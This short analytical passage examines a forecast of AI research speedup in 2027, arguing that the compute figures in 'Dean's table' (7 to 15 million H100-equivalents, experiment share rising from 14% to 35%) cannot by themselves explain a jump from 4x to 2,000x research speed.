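The capability forecast depends on much more than hardware. In Dean's table for 2027, the leading company's compute roughly doubles between the first and last quarters, from 7 million to 15 million H100-equivalents. The company also moves chips from other uses to research experiments, whose share rises from 14% to 35%, so compute for experiments grows about fivefold. Over the same period, the speed of its AI research rises from 4 times the normal pace to 2,000 times.

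A fivefold increase in experiments can't explain a 500-fold increase in speed unless AI researchers learn far more from each experiment. Dean expects compute for experiments to become a more important limit, and he describes his breakdown of the company's compute as a best guess. If progress depends mainly on the number of experiments, the scenario is much too fast even with all the hardware it assumes.

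If progress doesn't depend that closely on the supply of chips and power, a shortage of either would do little to slow the scenario. For example, if the company had only half the expected compute in late 2027, or 7.5 million H100-equivalents, it could give 35% of that to experiments and still have 2.7 times as much compute for them as at the start of the year.
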